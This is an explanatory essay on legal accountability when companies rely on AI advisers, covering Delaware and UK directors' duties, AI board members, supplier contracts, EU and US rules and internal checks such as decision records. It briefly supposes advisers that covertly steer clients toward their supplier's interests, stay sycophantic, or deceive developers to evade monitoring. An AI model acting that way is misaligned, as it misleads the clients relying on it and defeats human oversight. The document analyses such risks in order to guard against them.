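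In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about the severance package of Disney's former president, the Delaware Supreme Court listed several ways shareholders can defeat this defence. For example, they can show that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert, that the company chose the expert carelessly, or that the problem was too obvious to miss, whatever the expert said. A court could apply most of these tests to an AI adviser. It could ask, for instance, whether the company chose the model carefully, such as by testing it on past acquisitions.

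The main obstacle is the word "person" in the statute. A law firm's article on Mondaq argues that an AI cannot exercise professional judgement or take legal responsibility in the way the statute assumes, so directors must rely on the people who use and check the AI. The carmaker's finance chief could review the AI's valuation and present it as her own recommendation. The directors would then be relying on an officer, as the statute allows.

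This works as long as the finance chief can judge the valuation. If a superintelligent adviser produced a valuation she could not follow, the directors would be relying on her while she relied on the AI. By signing, she would become another person to blame for a valuation she could not check. The directors might also struggle to show that they reasonably believed the valuation was within her competence.

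The directors could instead claim to have relied on the supplier. A company can be a "person" in Delaware law, and boards regularly rely on investment banks. But an investment bank gives its opinion on a particular deal, whereas an AI supplier usually tells clients to check the output themselves. A board that had agreed to those terms would find it harder to argue that it reasonably treated the output as the supplier's expert opinion. No Delaware court appears to have decided either question.

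The protection matters most where a charter clause cannot shield directors, such as when they negligently approve an unlawful dividend, for which they can be personally liable. Section 172, whose text appears in Justia's *Liability of directors and committee members as to dividends or stock redemption* (2020), protects them if they relied in good faith on officers or suitable experts about whether the company could afford the payment. A board that took the figure for what the company could afford straight from an AI would run a risk it could avoid by having an accountant check the figure. Section 141(e) protects only directors, although executives will probably use an AI adviser far more often.

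### The British duty of independent judgement

Britain's Companies Act 2006 has no equivalent of section 141(e). Section 173 requires directors to "exercise independent judgment". Section 174 requires the care, skill and diligence expected of a reasonable person in the job, and more if the director has special expertise. Directors may take advice and usually follow it, but they must make the decision themselves.

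A British court therefore has less need to decide whether an AI counts as an expert. It can ask whether the directors considered the advice and reached their own conclusion. Directors who did not do so also have less protection. British law has no formal business judgment rule, although judges are reluctant to second-guess commercial decisions. The Act also forbids clauses that exempt directors from liability for negligence, though companies can still buy insurance for their directors.

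A director who always follows a superintelligent adviser could say in her defence that she had compared its record with her own and judged it more reliable. That defence is reasonable for a sales forecast, but weaker for a choice between closing a factory and accepting lower profits, because she also has to decide what the company should value. A court would probably want evidence that she had thought about the particular decision, but no court seems to have considered an adviser whose reasoning no director could follow.

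### Could an AI be a director?

Directors are fiduciaries, who must act in someone else's interests. The usual view is that an AI cannot hold such an office. Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ told Birchall that nobody can hold a bot personally responsible in law or vouch that it is fit to sit on a board. Fines, disqualification and prison are supposed to make directors careful, but it is unclear what these would mean for an AI. Delaware also requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being.

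In *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), Zhaoyi Li proposes changing such laws. Heminway reviews the proposal in *Bots as Corporate Directors* (2026). Li wants AI systems to serve as independent directors, in a role "between a human fiduciary and a tool". They would have votes but only a minority of seats. The law would set a minimum number of human directors, limit the AI's term and let shareholders take legal action against it. Li argues that this could reduce familiar problems with human boards, such as directors who are not truly independent of the executives they supervise.

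Li anticipates many of the objections, including biased training data, reasoning that nobody can inspect and human directors who defer too much to the AI. Heminway considers the article important but is not persuaded that boards should recruit AI colleagues. She observes that directors already use public AI tools not designed for boards, and asks how different that is from what Li proposes.

An AI director could be less independent than a human one if an executive chose its supplier, approved its training data and decided whether to renew the contract. A right to sue the AI would be worth little unless someone had to pay the judgment.

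Li builds on Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson's proposal that companies hire other firms to provide board services. Such a firm would have money and a reputation to lose. Some jurisdictions, including the Astana International Financial Centre in Kazakhstan, already allow companies to serve as directors.

Delaware is considering another way to create a defendant, an "artificial intelligence company" run by an AI agent. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, the head of Norm Ai, propose it in a commentary for Fortune (2026). The company could own property and be sued, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*. One human or organisation would have to keep it adequately funded, and would lose limited liability if they underfunded the company or used it for fraud. Nay's firm is building the system, according to The Next Web's *Delaware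 wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that legislators will probably receive the bill in 2027.

Such a company would run a business, not just give advice, but a supplier might also use such a company to sell advice. If the company had $5 million and its advice cost a client $300 million, the client could recover at most $5 million, unless a court decided that the company had been inadequately funded.

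### SKAI's vote in Kazakhstan

In September 2025 Kazakhstan's government elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund. The government is the fund's only shareholder, and the fund controls assets worth around 40% of the country's GDP. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model and analyses the board's decisions since 2008, along with other internal and external documents.

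An association of minority shareholders asked the financial regulator whether this was legal. According to the regulator's reply, which the association published and TASS reported in January 2026, only a natural person can be a director under Kazakhstan's company law, and this applies to every joint-stock company, including state-owned ones. The regulator added that an independent director is supposed to have professional judgement and to bear personal and fiduciary responsibility.

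The fund had argued that a special law lets its sole shareholder elect the board. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, answers that this law covers who elects directors and doesn't change the rule on who can be one. He also asks how SKAI could vote by post, since someone would have to sign its ballot and Kazakh directors may not delegate their duties. This matters in practice because the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee vote, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election.

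SKAI stayed on the board after the regulator's reply. HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a 2026 draft listing document for the fund's railway company, describes SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis". The fund originally told the Kazakh stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists it among the eight members and not among the four independent directors.

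Breaking the rule may have few consequences. Ospanov explains that a shareholder can challenge an unlawful board decision that harms its interests. He adds that a director who missed the meeting or voted against the decision can challenge it if it breached the required procedure. But the only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. Ospanov advises outside investors to seek written promises of compensation in case a court cancels a decision in which SKAI took part.

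SKAI's vote has probably mattered less than its analysis. According to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), a fund official said that SKAI gives a conclusion on every question and had voted in favour on nearly all of them, as had the other directors. If the board would have approved the same proposals anyway, SKAI's vote changed nothing. But its conclusions might have influenced the human directors, and could continue to do so if the fund removed SKAI's vote to comply with the law. In its account of its AI strategy, Samruk-Kazyna says it also wants its portfolio companies to take up to 70% of decisions with AI support. The rule that directors must be human does not restrict this.

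A court can try human directors and punish them if it finds them guilty. In November 2026 the authorities arrested the fund's chief executive, who also sat on its board, and charged him with corruption, according to Reuters' *Kazakhstan appoints ex-Astana mayor to head sovereign wealth fund after corruption arrests*. He has not been convicted, and Reuters reports no connection with SKAI.

### Can directors be blamed for ignoring AI?

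Jørgensen suggests that courts, regulators and investors may judge directors by what they could have discovered with AI. Her employer sells AI to boards and would benefit if directors believed this, but the argument has some legal basis. Delaware law expects directors to consider the important information reasonably available to them. If a few dollars' worth of computing would have revealed that a battery supplier was about to lose its largest customer, a court might find that the information was reasonably available.

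A well-known American precedent from outside company law is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing the weather warnings because they had no working radios. A federal appeals court held the owners liable even though most tugs did not carry radios at the time, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. The analogy with an AI adviser is imperfect because a radio was cheap and any captain could understand a storm warning, whereas a board has to decide whether an AI's warning is right.

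Directors probably face little legal risk for now. In *AI in the Boardroom*, the law firm Fenwick expects the business judgment rule to protect most decisions about AI strategy, including a decision not to adopt AI. It sees more danger in ignoring the risks of AI that the company already uses. Under Delaware's *Caremark* doctrine, directors can be personally liable for a sustained or systematic failure to oversee the company. Goodwin (2026) extends this duty of oversight to the board's own tools. An AI that chooses and frames what directors read is part of their information system, so they should approve it, set controls and review it regularly.

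Directors may feel pressure to follow an AI's advice before they have any legal duty to do so. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, expects directors to compare their decisions with the company AI's predictions. A director who overruled the AI and turned out to be wrong would then leave a record that shareholders could easily use against her. If she followed the AI and was wrong, she could cite that record in her defence. The business judgment rule should protect her in both cases if she acted carefully, but a cautious director might not want to rely on it. A superintelligent adviser with an excellent record would make refusal look even less reasonable, and directors could become too afraid to use their legal right to refuse.

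### What the supplier owes the client

A client that loses money on bad advice usually can't recover it from the AI supplier because of the contract between them. The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 make the client responsible for checking output, exclude lost profits and cap most claims at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. If the carmaker paid $2 million a year for advice and lost $300 million on the battery supplier, it could recover at most $2 million, less than 1% of the loss. It might get nothing, because it would first have to show that the AI supplier had broken a promise, and the AI supplier promises little about accuracy in these terms.

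Large clients can negotiate better terms, and some legal systems let courts reject unreasonable exclusions. Human consultants commonly cap their liability too. AI suppliers accept more responsibility for some risks. Both companies, for example, offer business clients protection against claims that a model's output infringes copyright. A supplier can roughly estimate the cost of those claims. Its losses from insuring every client's strategy would be much harder to estimate, especially because one error in a shared model could affect thousands of clients at once. A supplier confident in a superintelligent adviser could offer a higher cap, and clients could take a refusal as some indication of how far it trusted the advice.

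The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will not fill this gap. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software and AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape this liability.

However, only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. The carmaker's $300 million loss from a bad acquisition falls outside the directive because the carmaker is a company and the loss is not one of these kinds of damage.

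A patient injured after a hospital followed an AI adviser's maintenance schedule for its ventilators might have a claim, but a court might have to decide whether the advice was defective. The directive's introductory text excludes information as such from the definition of a product, and a wrong recommendation could be either a software fault or just incorrect information. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but abandoned the proposal in 2025.

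### When a consultancy stands between the client and the model

Deloitte Australia had to answer for AI errors in 2025. The government had paid it about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that it had used a model from OpenAI, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The government department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

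The government could complain to Deloitte, which had put its name on the report and wanted more government work, so the firm had a reason to settle quickly without a lawsuit. A client that had used the same model directly could have relied only on the model supplier's terms. Buying AI advice through a consultancy may therefore be worth the extra cost, even if the consultants add little analysis.

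But the refund covered only part of the fee and did not depend on whether the report had led anyone to make a worse decision. The errors were also easy to prove, since anyone can check whether a cited book exists. A superintelligent adviser should not invent references, but if it misjudged how a welfare reform would affect people, the client might need years to discover the error and might never be able to prove that a competent adviser would have avoided it.

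### Hiring advice and acquisition advice under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret or disregard the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

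The duties that the EU AI Act attaches to high-risk systems depend on the subject of the advice, regardless of how capable the adviser is or how much money is involved. The Act lists recruitment as high-risk, including systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates, even if a manager makes the final choice. It exempts minor tasks, such as preparatory work, unless the system profiles people. The list also covers decisions about promotion and dismissal, but not mergers or corporate strategy.

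Article 14 could apply to some uses of an adviser and not others. It does not apply if the carmaker asks whether to buy the battery supplier, but it probably does if the carmaker then asks which of the supplier's engineers to dismiss. A client that uses a general-purpose AI system for such a task may take on the AI supplier's legal duties under Article 25 if the AI supplier did not intend the system for high-risk uses.

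The oversight duty was due to apply to hiring systems from August 2, 2026. An amending law, which took effect in July 2026, postponed this to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

People affected by AI advice already have some protection. The *SCHUFA* case (2023) concerned a German agency that supplied credit scores to lenders. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under data-protection law if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The court reasoned that the score then effectively determines the result, even though the lender has the formal authority to decide. Such automated decisions are generally unlawful without a specific legal basis and safeguards.

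American courts are considering the supplier's role. After more than 100 unsuccessful job applications, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a recruitment software supplier, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she let the age-discrimination claims proceed on behalf of other applicants. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

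| | Advice on whom to hire | Advice on which company to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | The rejected applicant | Mainly the client's shareholders |
| Does Article 14 apply? | Yes, from December 2, 2027, with narrow exceptions | No |
| Who could sue the client or its directors | The applicant, under discrimination or data-protection law | Shareholders, usually on the company's behalf |
| Main obstacle | Finding out how the system affected the result | The business judgment rule |
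| Could the supplier have to pay? | Possibly, as the *Mobley* case may show | Usually no more than a year's fees |

The contrast is partly reasonable, because an applicant never agreed to the employer's choice of adviser, whereas shareholders chose to invest and can vote directors out. But thousands of employees can lose their jobs in an acquisition, and they have no say in the board's choice of adviser either.

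Article 14 would be hard to satisfy with a superintelligent hiring adviser. An employer could easily give a manager the power to ignore a ranking or switch the system off. It would be much harder to ensure that she could interpret a ranking based on thousands of small clues about how two finalists would perform in ten years. The supplier might have to make the adviser use fewer clues, which could make its advice worse, so that the manager could explain why one finalist got the job.

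## Which arrangements could keep the humans accountable?

Company law mostly settles who pays after a decision has gone wrong. If an organisation wants someone to be answerable when it makes the decision, it has to arrange that itself. Several measures can help, but any of them can become paperwork that a busy manager completes without exercising judgement. Governments and AI companies are also adding rules for suppliers, but so far these concern disasters such as cyberattacks and barely address the quality or impartiality of the advice a client buys.

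### What accountability needs

An organisation can hold a manager accountable for accepting an AI's recommendation only if it has named her in advance as the person responsible and given her the power to refuse. She also needs enough information and time to judge the recommendation. The organisation must record what she knew and why she decided as she did, and she must face consequences if she decided carelessly.

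Gaube and colleagues stress that organisations have to set up human oversight deliberately. This means assigning it to particular people, training them and giving them time for it. Those people need enough understanding to see when they should step in and enough control to do so. For example, a finance director who can veto a purchase also needs to be able to follow the case for it, and an analyst who finds a flaw in that case needs someone who is obliged to listen.

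The consequences for a person who accepts or refuses the adviser's recommendations should depend on how she decided, because a careful decision can still turn out badly. If her employer punishes only bad results that follow a refusal, she will learn to accept everything the adviser recommends. The employer also has to protect her when she refuses for good reasons and the adviser turns out to have been right.

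Under a Colorado law, consumers who receive an unfavourable AI-influenced decision on or after January 1, 2027 can ask for "meaningful human review" where that is commercially reasonable, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, and must not defer to the system's output. A federal court has temporarily barred the state's attorney general from starting to enforce the law. The law covers decisions about consumers, not company strategy, but a company could adopt the same standard in its own rules. The ban on deferring would be the hardest part to follow with a superintelligent adviser, because a well-trained reviewer might have very good reasons to defer.

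### Decisions reserved for people

Suppose an industrial pump manufacturer's AI adviser recommends buying a maker of leak sensors for $200 million. The company keeps a list of reserved decisions, which only a named person or the board may make. The list includes any purchase above $50 million, any factory closure, and any change to what the adviser may do without approval. The finance director is the named person for this purchase. The board will vote only if she approves, and her bonus does not depend on completing deals.

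The list is meant to stop a gradual handover, in which the company lets the adviser decide small matters, then larger ones, without anyone choosing to give up control. It causes some delay, and it will sometimes cost the company money, because the adviser may be the better judge. There is little evidence about how well such lists work. The survey of directors that Jørgensen cites shows only that many boards are considering them.

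A reserved decision becomes a formality if managers split a large purchase into several that each fall below the limit, or if the finance director approves every request. The company can prevent the first problem by applying the limit to the total of related purchases. The second is harder to solve, and most of the other measures are meant to solve it.

Reserving decisions about goals and acceptable limits for humans should remain useful however capable the adviser becomes. Before anyone asks for a recommendation, the pump maker's directors can decide whether they want to be in the sensor business and how much debt they would accept to enter it. A superintelligence might predict the consequences of each decision far better than the directors could, but they would still have to choose which consequences they prefer.

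### A judgement written before the advice

Three members of the pump maker's acquisitions team each value the sensor company from its accounts before they see the adviser's report or the asking price. They arrive at $145 million, $160 million and $190 million. The adviser then values it at $230 million and recommends paying $200 million.

The adviser's valuation is $40 million above the highest of the three figures people gave, so it has to explain that difference, though it may still be right. Without those figures, the team might have seen the adviser's $230 million, thought $200 million was a bargain and forgotten that nobody had expected to pay so much. Mitchell and colleagues note that writing down a view first also leaves a record for later audits.

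Having people decide before they see the AI's advice is meant to reduce anchoring and automation bias, and takes perhaps a week of three people's time. The evidence for it is mixed, but better than the evidence for most of the other measures. Deciding first reduced over-reliance in the food-choice experiment, but it did not protect the executives who forecast Nvidia's share price with ChatGPT.

The team can make its estimate useless as a check by writing a range as wide as $100 million to $300 million, which would fit almost any advice. It can also work backwards from the asking price. If the team's earlier ranges always contained the final price, someone should ask how the team made them.

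### Three claims, and what would stop the deal

The finance director asks the adviser which claims its $230 million valuation depends on, and how much the valuation would fall if each were false. Before the checks begin, she writes down who will check each claim and what result would stop the purchase at $200 million, because afterwards it would be easy to accept a disappointing result as good enough.

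| Claim | Value if it is false | Who checks it | What stops the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest customer, a water utility, will renew its contract next year | $180 million | The head of sales asks the utility, with the seller's permission | The utility has invited other bids or won't discuss renewal |
| A patent protects the sensor until 2034 | $185 million | An outside patent lawyer on a fixed fee | The patent expires earlier or faces a serious challenge |
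| The pump maker's own sales staff can raise sensor sales by 40% in three years | $170 million, if sales don't rise at all | Five regional sales managers, who have not seen the 40% figure | Their middle estimate is below 20% |

If any one of the three claims is false, $200 million is too much to pay. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is only 73%. The 20% limit in the last row comes from the adviser's own figures. A 40% increase in sales adds $60 million to the company's value, so each percentage point adds $1.5 million, and the company is worth $200 million at an increase of 20%.

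The utility says it intends to renew, and the lawyer finds nothing wrong with the patent. But the sales managers' middle estimate is 16%, which puts the value at $194 million. The finance director refuses to buy at $200 million and authorises an offer of up to $180 million.

Her refusal may be a mistake. The managers have never sold sensors, and the adviser may have studied hundreds of similar purchases. If the adviser is right about the 40%, refusing costs the company $30 million of value. A superintelligent adviser would be right about such things more often than the managers, so a rule that always preferred their estimate would cost the company more as the adviser improved. If the seller will wait, the pump maker could sell the sensors under licence in two regions for six months and see what happens to sales. The company would then have evidence that anyone there could read, rather than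 only two conflicting judgements.

### A second adviser

The adviser chose the three claims, so it could have left out a fourth. The pump maker therefore gives the sale documents, but not the adviser's report, to a second AI system from another supplier and asks for the most serious reason not to buy. The second system reports that the engineer who designed the sensor has an employment contract with only a month's notice. The company's lawyer reads the contract and confirms this. The finance director then makes any offer conditional on the engineer signing a longer contract.

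A second AI adviser to check the first costs little to run, but the client has to show confidential documents to another supplier and pay someone to investigate unfounded objections. A critic helped in some of Elasky and colleagues' tests, but two advisers may make the same errors.

This would most easily become a formality if staff only asked the second system whether it agreed and filed the answer. They could also rephrase the question until any objection disappears. The pump maker can prevent that by keeping every version of the question and every answer.

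### Disclosing conflicts of interest

The pump maker's contract requires its supplier to declare any interest in a purchase that the adviser recommends. The supplier discloses that the private-equity firm selling the sensor company also owns part of the supplier's services business. The adviser may have no information about this stake, and its valuation may be unbiased, but a part-owner of that business would still profit from a high price.

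Disclosure alone does little to protect a client, as Salvi and colleagues found with their labelled e-books. So if the supplier has a financial link to the other side of a deal, the pump maker's rules also require an independent valuation from an outside firm with no such link. If the valuation cost $300,000, that would be 0.15% of the deal's price.

A supplier can make conflict-of-interest disclosure useless by sending every client the same forty pages of possible conflicts, which nobody will read. A client does better to ask one narrow question about the supplier's commercial conflicts for each large decision. Even an honest answer won't cover bias from the AI's training.

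### The decision record

The record of the sensor deal is a short file that the company closes on the day of the decision. It contains:

- the exact question put to the adviser, the version of the model, and the documents it could read
- the three valuations, with proof that the team wrote them before seeing the report
- the adviser's recommendation in its original wording
- the result of each check, with the name of the person who made it
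- the second adviser's objection and what the company did about it
- the supplier's declaration of its interest
- the finance director's reasons for refusing, in her own words, and what would have changed her mind
- two forecasts to look at in a year: whether the utility has renewed, and how sensor sales have grown under their eventual owner

The file is meant to prevent people from changing their account of a decision afterwards. Without it, a manager who followed bad advice can say that she had doubts, and one who ignored good advice can say that it was never clear. The file takes perhaps two days to put together. Shareholders' lawyers may one day read it, which tempts people to write cautiously and say little.

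Researchers do not seem to have tested such records on AI advice. Surgical checklists are a rough comparison, since they also make people stop and confirm things before an irreversible step. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Alex Haynes and colleagues found that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced a checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths after hospitals across Ontario adopted checklists. Neither study was randomised, and the difference has several possible explanations. One is that staff in Ontario often ticked the boxes without having the conversation the checklist was meant to prompt.

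A decision record does little to keep people accountable if the AI adviser writes it. A capable model could produce a thoughtful page of reasons for a finance director to sign, and nobody reading it later could tell whether she had thought about the deal at all. She should write the reasons herself, even if they are short and badly written.

Someone who took no part in the deal should read the file a year later, because managers will soon stop taking care over the files if nobody reads them. If the finance director approved the purchase despite a sales estimate below 20% and gave no reason, the company could take away her authority over acquisitions, even if the purchase made money.

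### Working without the adviser

In an exit test, an organisation switches off the adviser for a set period to find out what it can still do. Once a year, the pump maker's team spends two weeks valuing a possible purchase without any AI. Its technical staff also check that they can open the records of past deals without the supplier's software and that the second supplier's system can read them.

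An exit test is meant to reveal deskilling and dependence while the company still has time to correct them. It takes 50 days of work a year if five people take part for ten working days each. There is no direct evidence that exit tests preserve skill or make it easier to leave a supplier.

Before the test, the company should write down what would count as failure and what it would then do. The pump maker might decide that the team fails if it cannot produce a valuation in the two weeks, or misses that a major customer's contract is about to end. If the team failed, the company would train or hire people before it renewed the supplier's contract. Without this commitment, managers can describe any result as a useful lesson. They can also schedule the test for the quietest two weeks of the year, or ignore staff who consult a different AI on their phones.

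People would always do worse without a superintelligent adviser, so comparing their work with the adviser's would show only that the adviser was better. A test of how they manage without it would have to set a lower standard, such as whether the company could pay its staff, keep its factories safe and recognise which decisions it should postpone.

### How to tell when approval has become routine

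The finance director rejected this recommendation, but she might approve the next thirty without asking any questions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest monitoring how often reviewers disagree with an AI agent and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. They also suggest prompts at important moments, such as "What evidence would change your mind?"

The rate of disagreement is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose the pump maker's managers refused 8% of recommendations last year and 2% this year. They may have stopped paying attention, or the adviser may have improved. The company can tell which by planting errors in the recommendations. If managers caught 12 of 20 planted errors last year and only 4 of 20 this year, better advice does not explain that drop.

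Mitchell and colleagues also point out that some measures, such as planting errors and barring reviewers from profiting from approval, keep working when the reviewer is tired or has lost skill. These measures are therefore useful with a stronger adviser, up to a point. A company can plant only errors that somebody there understands well enough to invent, and a superintelligent adviser's real mistakes might look nothing like them.

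### Why clients need rules for suppliers

A client can control its own decisions, but it can't inspect the supplier's training data or see what the adviser tells other companies. An external evaluator working inside the supplier could do both, so it would have a much better chance of finding a slant in the advice and identifying its cause.

It matters who chooses and pays the evaluator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. An AI adviser's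 impartiality is harder to check than a pollution reading, but in both cases an auditor who hopes to be hired again is tempted to report what the client wants.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies voluntarily agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its own models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and give the reports to an independent committee of its board.

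The companies have since agreed on dates, though no law requires them to follow through. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls should follow by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then too.

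The accord does not specify who may act as an auditor. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it leaves independence and conflicts of interest undefined, so one company could hire a rigorous evaluator while another hires the firm that designed its controls. The objection is sound, even though Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules.

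The pump maker would learn little from even a rigorous audit under the accord, because the monitoring concentrates on cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and preventing models from gaining unauthorized access to computer systems. An adviser could pass every check and still overvalue companies that its supplier's investors want to sell.

### Illinois's audit law and California's auditor registry

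Illinois has a stricter law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the first state law to require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Fox 32 Chicago, *New Illinois laws in 2027*), but the audits do not begin until 2028.

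The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* addresses some of Desai's questions. It covers developers with revenue above $500 million a year whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a version with its secrets removed. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year.

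The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and with its own published plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with making a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The list does not include ordinary bad advice, even if it causes large losses.

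Two parts of the law bear on hidden influence, though neither addresses it directly. The developer must set out in its plan how it protects unreleased models from unauthorised changes, including changes by its own staff, so an audit might reveal weak defences against an insider who wanted to plant a loyalty. An adviser that secretly steered its client might also count as evading its user's control, but that wouldn't help the pump maker, because a $200 million purchase is far too small to qualify.

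Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition includes a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, but not a model that deceives a client about a corporate takeover. Tam reports in *United States* that California already requires large developers to report critical incidents and that New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Bills in Congress would require audits and incident reports nationally, but none has become law.

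A reporting system for advice, which none of these laws creates, would be more useful to clients. Companies could confidentially report recommendations that turned out to favour the supplier or its partners, and an outside body could pool the reports.

California has concentrated on the auditors. According to CIO Dive, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, and SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) explains that an earlier version of AB 1405 applied its minimum standards to audits under state statutes. No statute requires an audit of whether business advice is impartial, so the registry will help the pump maker mainly as a list of people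 it could hire.

### Published rules of model conduct

Suppliers' published model specifications come closest to covering the advice itself. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, instructs models not to flatter users or steer them to serve the models' own agendas. Anthropic publishes a similar document for Claude. If a model follows such rules, its advice should be less sycophantic and more impartial.

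These documents describe what the supplier intends, and training may not achieve it. Models were still sycophantic in tests long after suppliers had told them not to be. A client could get more from the rules by copying the relevant sentences into its contract and adding a test. The pump maker and its supplier might agree that the pump maker can end the contract without a penalty if swapping the names of two companies changes more than 2% of recommendations.

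| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does it reach the quality or impartiality of advice? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines on December 31 | No |
| Illinois SB 315: audits | Required from January 2028 | Barely, through protection against unauthorised changes to models |
| Illinois SB 315: incident reports | Law takes effect in January 2027 | Only if the harm is catastrophic |
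| California AB 1405 | Signed in September | No, but clients could hire registered auditors |
| Published rules of model conduct | Voluntary and already in use | Yes, as a statement of what the supplier intends |

### Does competition punish careful companies?

A company that takes all these precautions may lose to one that takes none. Suppose an adviser's recommendations to buy are right 90% of the time, and that a good purchase gains $40 million and a bad one loses $60 million. A company that follows every recommendation gains an average of $30 million per purchase (0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 60).

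A careful company spends $1 million on checks, which stop half of the bad purchases and 5% of the good ones. Its expected gain is $30.2 million, so the checks barely pay for themselves. But if a faster rival takes one deal in ten while the company is still checking, its expected gain falls to $27.1 million.

Regulators can remove a faster rival's advantage by making everyone wait. American rules already require a tender offer, a public bid for a listed company's shares, to stay open for at least 20 business days, so a bidder can't force shareholders to decide overnight. In private purchases, the buyer can often negotiate a period in which the seller may not talk to other buyers. The pressure to decide quickly is therefore weaker for acquisitions than for decisions companies make every hour, such as setting prices.

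Complying with rules also costs money, which some companies can afford more easily than others. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues in CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* that conflicting state laws will hurt start-ups and weaken American competitiveness. That is a good argument for one national rule, but a weaker one for having no rule. Desai similarly argues that audits could leave gaps in the market if smaller developers can't afford them.

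Voluntary promises might spread careful practice without a new law. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) observes that commitments like the White House accord can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If large clients routinely kept decision records, a court might ask why a defendant had none.

Insurers could reward careful companies. Buyers of companies can already insure against false statements by the seller, but the insurer usually wants to see how the buyer investigated the target and may refuse to cover anything the buyer did not look into. An insurer that covers directors against lawsuits could similarly charge less if the company keeps decision records and plants errors. Some of the necessary standards are appearing. Desai describes a joint scheme from the American accountants' body AICPA and the AI standards company AIUC that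 combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

Insurers base premiums on what they can observe, and they can more easily check that a file is complete than that a finance director was attentive. They would also worry about correlated errors, because all the claims would arrive together.

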